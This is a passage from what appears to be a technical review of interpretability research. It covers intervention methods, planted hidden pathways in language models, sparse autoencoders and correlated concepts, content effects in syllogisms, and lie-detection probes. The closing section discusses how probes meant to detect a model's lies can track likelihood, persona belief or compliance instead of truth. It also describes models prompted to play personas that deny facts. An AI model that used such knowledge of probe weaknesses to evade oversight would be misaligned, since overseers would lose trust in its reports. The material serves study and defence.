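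Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers, but others activate a hidden pathway. In one example, a neuron outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every natural input of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, and this output alone changes the answer to A.

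Grant and colleagues propose training DAS with a penalty for moving away from natural activations that have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that hidden pathways may still be active even when activations stay closer to natural ones, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

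In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task came mainly through them. On verb agreement, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share was at most 76%, and below 10% in GPT-2.

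Distance from natural activations detected these cases worse than chance on the pronoun task, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen got better results from later layers, where they forced each neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.82, except when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In that case, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

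In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that one kind of hidden pathway is rare, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed within range. It also does not cover pathways through attention, which account for about half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured in earlier layers. Overshooting could therefore be widespread despite the low figure.

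A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers worked better than one on distance at the point of intervention. In GPT-2, it cut the share of DAS's pronoun successes that came through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. Liu and Chen have not tried it on larger models.

### Mappings that fit any hypothesis

DAS looks for variables along straight lines, and a more flexible method could find variables that the model stores in other ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a method with unlimited flexibility can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that the activations still distinguish every input. A flexible enough mapping can then itself compute the hypothesised variable and translate each change to that variable into an activation that gives the required output.

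Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights, so a perfect score from an unrestricted mapping is not evidence about the model. The theorem does not apply to linear mappings, but these would miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to choose between the two risks. However, they found that simpler mappings became sufficient as training progressed, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one at the same level of flexibility may still be informative.

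*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the interventions that their proof guarantees exist. But this difficulty is only a limited safeguard, since they did find perfect mappings for untrained models.

Linear mappings can also give misleading results. Intervening on a single direction was enough to cause the overshoot in the film reviews, and *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. With linear mappings more general than the rotations that DAS uses, an intervention could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although the two had no causal connection in the model.

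## Sentences in which the correlation between concepts is set by hand

A method that separates two properties in one dataset may fail in another where they are more strongly correlated. Researchers can't control these correlations in real-world data such as RAVEL's cities. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead generated sentences with four labelled concepts and raised the correlation between two of them step by step. At each step, they checked whether probes and sparse autoencoders still found a separate feature for each concept.

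### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

Suppose two independent factors, an object's size and its brightness, generate a set of images, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and we can calculate the size and brightness from them. The images could just as well have come from this new pair, so we can't identify the original pair from unlabelled images alone.

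*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem also arises for factors that are not normally distributed. For any set of independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one and the data stay the same. The proof puts no restriction on how the factors produce the images. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated factors. A method may still separate the factors in practice, but only if its assumptions happen to fit the data.

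Researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets, to test whether existing methods made suitable assumptions. All six methods were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. Each method used a different way to encourage the numbers to be independent. The images showed simple objects that varied in known factors such as size, colour and position, and the researchers checked whether the models represented each factor with a separate number.

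The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength of pressure together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. They also took the settings that had done best on one dataset and score and reused them with a new seed. These settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score, but 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and score.

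These benchmarks were also easier than most real data because the standard datasets contain every combination of factors equally often. All four cells of the table in the first section therefore have examples.

### Images with correlated factors

Tall people tend to have long feet, so a network trained on photographs of people might encode height and foot length as a single "size". Träuble, Creager and colleagues studied this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020) by training 4,260 models on the same kind of images, with one pair of factors correlated.

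They first proved that the usual training works against separating correlated factors. A variational autoencoder treats its internal numbers as independent, so if it has one number per correlated factor, it will assign probability to combinations that the data lack, such as very short people with very long feet, and fit the data less well. Under the proof's assumptions, a model that fits the data perfectly must mix the factors.

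The experimental results were consistent with this, although the size of the effect varied. Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to separate two factors in the model's internal variables. For an object's size and the viewing angle, the score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while other pairs in the same images stayed at about 0.09. In two other datasets, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard scores that cover all factors at once did not reveal the problem.

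In the affected models, one number typically tracked the shared trend of size and angle rising together, and another tracked the small departures from it, much like the sum and difference above. This is a milder fault than storing only one merged variable, because both factors can still be recovered. One such model could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data.

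### What extra information helps

Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at a weaker correlation. Labels were unnecessary if the training images came in pairs that differed in exactly one factor, even though the model wasn't told which one. Models trained on these pairs often separated the factors perfectly at every correlation strength. The pairs followed the correlation too, so size usually changed only slightly at a given angle, but these small changes were enough to learn from.

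Interventions on single factors and recordings over time can also make recovery possible. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves that merely filtering the data can be enough, for example by keeping only images of dark red objects. Its guarantee covers *n* chosen concepts and needs *n* + 2 sufficiently varied datasets. Most earlier guarantees needed about as many datasets as the underlying representation has dimensions, because they aimed to recover all of it. The proof assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in that representation and that different representations never produce the same data.

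Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of pairs to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Their *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) receives the difference between a model's activations on two texts. Concepts that the texts share cancel out, and the SSAE has to reconstruct what is left from as few features as possible. If a pair differs only in tense, an SSAE with one feature for tense and one for sentiment needs a single active feature to describe the change, while an SSAE with features for the sum and difference of the two concepts needs both. Sparsity therefore favours separate features.

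The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The model encodes concepts linearly, and the directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent.
- The changes are varied enough to involve every one of these concepts.
- For any two concepts, some pairs of texts differ in one and not in the other.
- The changes vary continuously in size.

The concepts may be correlated, and nearly all of them may change in every pair. The last condition is awkward for a concept like tense, which is either past or present.

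### Scoring separate encoding

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the most common score. A researcher matches each concept to the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it, then averages these correlations.

A second set of scores starts with a classifier that predicts each concept from all the features. The researcher records how much each feature contributes to each prediction. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connected these scores to the theory above.

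- *Disentanglement* is 1 if each feature helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if each contributes equally to all of them.
- *Completeness* is 1 if a single feature predicts each concept, and 0 if all features contribute equally. It has nothing to do with the completeness of an intervention in the verb experiments.
- *Informativeness* measures how accurately the classifier predicts the concepts.

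Disentanglement and completeness use the same formula. If *p*₁ to *p*<sub>K</sub> are the shares of a feature's contributions that go to each of *K* concepts, the feature's disentanglement is 1 + Σ *p* log<sub>K</sub> *p*. Completeness uses each feature's share of the contributions to predicting one concept, and the base of the logarithm is the number of features.

Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense and half are positive, independently of each other. The table compares three sets of features.

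| Features | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for past tense, one for positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum and the difference of those two | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two per concept, each active on a random half of its sentences | 0.58 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, a classifier can recover the tense exactly by adding the two features, but changing either one changes both concepts. In the third row, no feature mixes the concepts, but each misses half of the sentences it should detect. The MCC is lower in the third row than in the second, although only the second row's features mix the concepts.

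Correlation can also inflate the MCC. If past tense and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.9 in the test sentences, the sum in the second row would correlate at 0.97 with each of them. If the same feature may count for both concepts, the MCC would rise to 0.97, although the features are no better than before. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, proved that the MCC of mixed features approaches 1 as the concepts become perfectly correlated. They also found that disentanglement can rise just because there are more features. For one kind of mixed features, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten.

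### Raising the correlation

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that fills sentence templates with words suited to each concept. It produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The researchers raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 by including more sentences that had both. They kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences, which avoids the inflated MCC described above.

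The correlation affected only the probes and the SAEs. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were already trained, and probes trained on balanced data could detect each concept in them almost perfectly. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can separate concepts that the model already distinguishes. It can't show what a model would learn if its training data had this correlation.

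The probes had much the highest MCC at most correlations. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined, and fell sharply from 0.9. The methods that learn features without labels compared as follows:

- **ReLU SAEs**, the simplest kind, penalise the total activity of the features. They scored lower than the best of the others.
- **Top-K SAEs** keep only the 128 most active features for each input. They did well overall but were weaker on positive sentiment.
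- **SpADE** activates features according to how close the activation is to a set of learned reference points. It held steady up to 0.5 and then declined.
- **SSAEs** were the best or close to the best, and their MCC stayed about the same up to a correlation of 1.
- **Public SAEs**, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

A second experiment correlated the past tense with the passive voice and gave similar results, except that the public SAEs were far better at detecting the past tense.

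Joshi and colleagues had found a larger advantage for SSAEs in a simpler test on Gemma-2-2B, with two correlated concepts. The SSAE reached an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.50 to 0.58 for four kinds of SAE. No training pair in that test differed in both concepts, which is ideal for an SSAE. On texts about sycophancy, the probe scored 1.00, the SSAE 0.71 and the best SAE 0.63.

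The other scores help explain why the MCCs were well below 1. All the SAEs had high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness, like the third row of the small example. A probe restricted to a few SAE features generally kept improving until it had about ten of them. The high disentanglement may partly reflect how many features an SAE has for each concept, but that doesn't fully explain it, because the models' raw neurons also far outnumber the concepts and scored lower.

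How well an SAE reconstructs activations, the usual measure of its quality, does not show whether it has mixed correlated features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features and found that stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered probing accuracy. This fits earlier findings that SAEs combine correlated features into one.

### What total correlation rules out

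If the scientific sentences are exactly the positive ones, probes for the two concepts have identical labels, as with gender and profession in the biographies. Mueller and colleagues accept that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. In theory, a couple of sentences that break the correlation are enough to separate them.

This makes the SSAEs' steady score at a correlation of 1 puzzling. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory predicts it, but the theory requires some pairs of texts to differ in one concept and not the other. Their description of the sampling suggests an explanation. They made scientific sentences positive but chose the sentiment of all other sentences at random. If they also did this at a correlation of 1, the data still included many positive sentences about news or fantasy, so only one of the two off-diagonal cells (negative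 scientific sentences) was empty. SSAEs also train without labels, so identical labels cannot affect their training, although matching features to concepts still requires labels.

Samples of generated text suggest that training an SAE at a correlation of 1 made steering somewhat less selective. The researchers steered Gemma toward science after the words "Once upon a time". With a Top-K SAE trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, Gemma wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. With one trained at a correlation of 1, it wrote about a "brave" little girl with a heart condition, so the text became more positive as well as more medical.

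### Steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues tested whether changing a feature that responds to only one concept changes only that concept. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They then used probes in the model's last layer to measure how far the log odds of every concept value moved.

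They define a feature's *selectivity* as the size of its effect on the intended value divided by the summed sizes of its effects on all values of the other concepts. If steering toward science raises the log odds of science by 2 and changes the log odds of the voice, tense and sentiment values by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.5. A perfectly selective feature would have no effect on the other concepts, so its selectivity would be infinite. The table shows the average selectivity for each kind of SAE at training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

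| | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

For ReLU SAEs, the side effects on the seven to nine other values totaled three to four times the intended effect, but the average side effect was a little under half the size of the intended one. For the Top-K SAE in the first column, the average was about 15% of the intended effect. A few features did much better than average, and one SSAE feature reached 1.29.

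Selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons, so the correlation in the training sentences was not the main cause. The SSAEs had a steadier MCC, but they were less selective than the Top-K SAEs in every column.

Joshi and colleagues report that a higher MCC generally goes with more accurate steering. They measured accuracy by how closely the steering direction matched the real difference between texts that differ in one concept, but a direction can match well and still change other concepts. However, when they gave the SSAE more features than there were concepts, steering became more accurate while the MCC fell substantially.

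Mueller and colleagues may have steered the wrong features, since earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with the features that had the largest estimated effect on the probe for the intended concept. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports an even wider gap between the statistics used to find features and the effects of steering them. In four sets of comparisons, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the coefficient had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

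### Separate effects that are still unselective

Side effects might arise because features interfere with each other inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an *R*² of at least 0.98 for every SAE and model, even at a training correlation of 0.9. They call features whose effects add in this way *disjoint*.

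Features can be both disjoint and unselective. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, *x* for the tense feature and *y* for the sentiment feature. The later layers compute the log odds of the past tense as *x* and the log odds of positive sentiment as 0.5*x* + *y*.

| Change | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise *x* by 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise *y* by 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Do both | +2 | +4 |

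The effects of the two features add exactly, because there is no interaction term, such as one in *xy*, to make the effect of one feature depend on the value of the other. The features also lie at right angles. But the tense feature still changes the sentiment, because the later layers use *x* for both tense and sentiment. The tense feature would be selective only if the 0.5 were zero, and that doesn't depend on the angle between the features or on whether their effects add.

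For SSAEs, the additivity test could hardly have failed. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, which is also where the linear probes measure the result, so no later layer could make the features interact. The test is more informative for the other SAEs, which they trained on a middle layer.

The probes may account for some of the side effects. They were at chance on the concepts they were not meant to detect, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the SAE features cause the side effects. But a sentiment probe can give tense a small weight that rarely changes its answer on ordinary sentences. Setting a tense feature to five times its normal maximum would make the effect of that weight visible. The selectivity scores come only from this strong setting, which may also push the activations outside their natural range.

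Measuring only the intended concept would hide an edit's side effects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test in which the correct result of each edit was known. As the experimenters made the concept depend more on the properties that the edit should preserve, every edit still succeeded according to a probe for the concept, but the error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206. That was still far below the error from making no edit.

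## Logical validity and plausibility in syllogisms

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Most valid arguments in ordinary text probably have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so a model could learn to judge validity by whether the conclusion sounds true. The plausibility of the conclusion is then a proxy for validity, the target fact. People make this mistake too. Researchers call the influence of plausibility on judgements of validity a *content effect*.

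Validity and plausibility are easy to separate in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Researchers can therefore write examples for all four cells of the table in the first section, and test a model's answers and its internal directions on the same arguments.

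### Measuring the content effect

For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) wrote 1,280 syllogisms using all 64 combinations of premises and ten sets of words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions, and about 42% were valid. Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B was right.

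| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 60.9% |
| **Invalid argument** | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the content effect (CE) is the average advantage that the model gets when plausibility points to the right answer:

CE = ½ [(*A*<sub>valid, true</sub> − *A*<sub>valid, false</sub>) + (*A*<sub>invalid, false</sub> − *A*<sub>invalid, true</sub>)]

The effect here is ½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points, or 0.348. On average, a true conclusion makes the model about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". A model that called every argument valid would score 0, so a general preference for one answer can't produce the effect by itself.

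When the conclusion was true, the model answered "valid" for 100% of valid arguments and 32.5% of invalid ones. When the conclusion was false, it did so for 60.9% of valid arguments and 2.0% of invalid ones. By these same four numbers, validity raised the rate of "valid" answers by an average of 63 percentage points. The model therefore used both validity and its proxy, plausibility, but validity had the larger effect.

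When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before answering, its content effect fell to 0.096 and its accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 without step-by-step reasoning and from −0.01 to 0.15 with it. The effect dropped in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it stayed at about 0.06. Small differences between these scores may mean little because the test set had only 384 arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on content effects, warns that its data and metrics may not reliably distinguish a real effect from noise.

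### Two directions that partly coincide

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for a direction for each property. They gave the models a second task, which was to say whether each of 1,056 conclusions was true or false when it stood alone. For each task and layer, they took the activations at the last token before the answer and calculated the *difference of means*:

*v* = average activation when the model answers "valid" − average activation when it answers "invalid".

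The plausibility direction is the same difference, taken between "true" and "false" answers. Both directions use the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, because the researchers wanted to know what the model treats as valid or true.

They measured *steering power*, which is the share of answers that change when they add the direction to the activation if the model was going to give the negative answer, or subtract it if the model was going to give the positive one. In late layers, steering power was close to 1 for both tasks. This is unsurprising given how the directions are calculated. If the average activation is (5, 1) before "valid" and (1, −1) before "invalid", the direction is their difference, (4, 2), and adding it to a typical "invalid" activation produces a typical "valid" one. As with the edits to BERT's verbs, high steering power doesn't show what the model based its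 answer on.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.53 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48. For comparison, the researchers calculated directions for two other tasks, judging whether a request was harmful and judging whether one term was broader or narrower than another. The cosine similarity with the validity direction was 0.10 to 0.13 for one task and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

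Each direction also steered the other judgement. Adding the plausibility direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a steering power above 0.75 in both cases. The exception, Qwen3-4B, reached about 0.5.

Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and prompting style, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a 0.056 increase in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models confuse validity with plausibility because they represent the two in overlapping ways.

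### Could a general yes-or-no direction explain this?

"Valid" and "true" are both affirmative, and "invalid" and "false" are both negative. If a model has one direction for affirming and denying, that direction will be part of the difference-of-means vectors for both validity and plausibility. Each vector will then steer the model's answers on the other task, even if validity and plausibility are otherwise represented separately.

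The controls don't rule this out, though they show that two tasks can share a two-answer format without having similar directions. In one control, the answers "broader" and "narrower" don't affirm or deny anything. In the other, the positive answer, "harmless", denies that a request is harmful. A better control would be an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether a number is even. The researchers also didn't test whether the control directions could steer judgements of validity.

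*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) gives evidence that general yes-or-no directions exist. Armstrong put a "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed the model's answer to another question about chess. In each of 22 models, removing a single direction shared across topics left at most 17% of the effect. However, Armstrong found this direction at the answer, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues worked just before the answer.

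In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the activations just before the answer. They asked models to judge the same input under different instructions, for example whether a proposed answer was correct or whether it was *incorrect*, so that the same judgement required "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The resulting changes in the activations were mostly confined to about eight dimensions. On average, these dimensions contained half of the squared length of the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers.

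This is enough to produce most of the similarity between validity and plausibility. If two directions each have half of their squared length along one shared answer direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine similarity is 0.5. This is the best case for the explanation, since the two directions could point different ways within the eight dimensions. The figure of one half also comes from judgements of correctness, not of validity or plausibility.

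Jang and colleagues also tested entailment, which is close to validity because it concerns whether one statement follows from another. The direction they found with the ordinary question distinguished statements that followed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.87. With the negated question, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. After they removed the part of the direction that depended on how the model had to answer, it was 0.83. They had identified that part using negated questions about correctness but none about entailment, so at least some of it is common to both kinds of judgement.

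The rest of the direction does seem to represent a judgement of correctness. Steering along the yes-or-no direction for correctness also changed the answer when models had to reply "A" or "B", although the effect was about half as large, and only a fifth as large when "B" meant correct. If the direction only represented the word "yes", steering along it should not have changed these answers.

The correlation between similarity and bias could also come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues defined their directions, even if the overlap between the directions had no effect on the answers. Because Qwen2.5-32B is biased, the arguments it labels valid tend to have true conclusions. If the four groups were equally large, the accuracies above would mean that 68% of the arguments it labeled valid had true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it labeled invalid. The validity direction would then contain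 part of any separate direction for true conclusions, and a larger part in a more biased model.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. This is hard to reconcile with either explanation, because if the similarity caused the content effect, or the content effect caused the similarity, both should have fallen.

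Two experiments would help. In the first, researchers would ask the model whether an argument is *invalid*, so that "yes" means invalid. A plausibility direction that affects the judgement of validity should make the model answer "no" more often, while a general yes direction should make it answer "yes" more often. In the second, they would delete the plausibility direction while the model judges validity and see whether the content effect falls. The behavioural result doesn't depend on either experiment, because it comes directly from changing the arguments. It is still uncertain whether a conclusion's plausibility affects the answer through the direction that the researchers found.

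### Corrective vectors

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged the activations over all validity questions, subtracted the average over all plausibility questions and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector to the activations whenever the model judged validity, to push them away from whatever is specific to judging plausibility. They chose the layer where this reduced the content effect most without losing much accuracy.

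| | Content effect before | Content effect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.072 | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.043 | 86.5% | 96.7% |

In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector removed most of the proxy's influence but barely improved the model's judgments of validity. The accuracy in the table is the average over the four groups, so it equals 50% plus half of validity's influence on the answer. That influence rose only from 63 to 64 points, while plausibility's fell from 35 to 7. The model must have started making mistakes where plausibility had helped it. The improvement looks much larger for Qwen3-14B, but the paper lists the same accuracy, 96.7%, elsewhere for that model with step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

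It is also unclear why the vector works. The two tasks have different instructions, and only one includes premises, so the vector contains these differences too. Adding it shifts every input equally, as with the formatting vector in the reward models, so the differences between inputs stay the same at that layer. Any reduction in the bias must therefore come from how later layers respond.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation when it was wrong from its average activation when it was right. Adding this vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. One would expect this pattern if the vector simply made one answer more likely. *The Truth Was Never Gone*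 (2026) similarly argues that, when steering with a truth direction, such a pattern can't distinguish a feature the model uses from an answer bias.

In Llama-3.2-3B, no fixed amount of the vector helped. Valentino and colleagues therefore compared each new activation with stored activations from arguments labelled valid or invalid, and used the labels of the most similar ones to choose whether to add or subtract the vector. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. But the stored labels determine which answer the intervention pushes the model toward, so much of the improvement may come from this comparison rather than the model's own reasoning.

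A similar doubt applies to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026). They paired each syllogism with a version that used letters, such as "All X need Y", which has no plausible or implausible content. They then trained small networks to predict the activation for the letter version from the activation for the original, and mixed the prediction into the model's activations. A score that multiplies accuracy by one minus the bias rose from 58 to 97 on average across six models. However, the training pulled each prediction towards letter arguments of the same validity and away from those of the opposite validity, so the small networks may themselves have learned to classify the arguments. The networks were trained only on English, and the score rose much less in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 52 to 68.

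### Causal questions that contradict common sense

If a model's activations indicate validity more reliably than its answers do, the model may have the right information and fail to use it. Ding and Zhang (2026) make this claim about causal questions in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They used 80 questions whose text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense identified the answer supported by the text at least 97% of the time in every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models' internal states reflect the evidence, but their answers are based on common sense.

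The second half of this conclusion is doubtful. A model that relied on common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong and nearly all of the ordinary ones right. Qwen2.5-7B got 50% of these questions and 54% of the ordinary ones right, which looks more like guessing.

The probe's result is also less clear than it seems. Each question appeared in two versions, one asking whether the first thing causes the second and one asking the reverse. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label the probe learned is partly confounded with the question's format, so they rely on a stricter set that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On the main version of that set, the probe and the model's answers were both always right, so the gap between them disappeared.

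The interventions don't show that the model's answer depends on the information the probe detects. Changing only the activation's component along the causal direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Another intervention copied the whole last-layer activation at the last token from a different question. That activation completely determines the answer, so the model gave the other question's answer. This happened to correct 24 of 42 wrong answers when the activation came from an ordinary question the model had answered correctly, compared with 13 when it came from a random question.

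Changing the answer format gives better evidence that the models had the information. Qwen2.5-7B got 26% right when asked whether one thing causes another, but 99% when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow was always A, so a preference for that letter could have raised the score. But when A stood for "Yes" and was again always correct, the model chose it less than 40% of the time.

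## Truth and its correlates in lie-detection probes

Ding and Zhang argued that a model can answer wrongly while its activations indicate the right answer. Lie detectors for language models depend on such gaps, because a lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false. Researchers therefore train a probe on activations from true and false statements, then use it to flag outputs that the model represents as false. The probe is meant to track whether a statement is true, or at least whether it agrees with what the model believes.

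In the training data, true statements are usually also more likely than false ones, match what the speaker believes, and follow the instructions. A probe that learned any of these proxies instead of truth would do well on such data.

### Negated sentences

The first failure researchers traced in this way involved the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. One, a classifier trained on simple statements, failed on their negations.

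| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |

A probe trained only on sentences like the first two could be detecting either truth or the match. If it detects the match, it will misclassify both of the last two.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to fix this failure in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions that together separate true from false statements. Along the first, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the second, true and false statements swap sides when they are negated, so in sentences about cities this direction tracks whether the named city and country match. A classifier that uses both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones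 with 94% accuracy.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracks the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative sentences was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, it worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. The model may first represent whether two names belong together and only later represent whether the sentence is true.

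### How the other correlates get in

Training on affirmative and negated sentences together removes the match as a cue. That leaves at least three others, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set out to test:

- *Likelihood.* Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot usually gives true statements a higher probability than false ones.
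- *Persona belief.* A model can play characters with many different views, but the training sets don't separate what the current character believes from what the default assistant believes.
- *Compliance.* Honesty is one of the rules that developers train a chatbot to follow, so a lie also breaks a rule.

Some training sets make the problem worse by including instructions to lie. In one common method, researchers place the same true scientific fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, and label the two cases honest and dishonest. They leave out the last five tokens so that the sentence could still turn out true or false. The label then depends entirely on the instruction, and the training data contains no false statements.

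### Fifteen personas who deny known facts

To find out what such probes detect, von Klinski and colleagues had three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five personas came from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the persona without telling the model what to answer. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the default assistant said it was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

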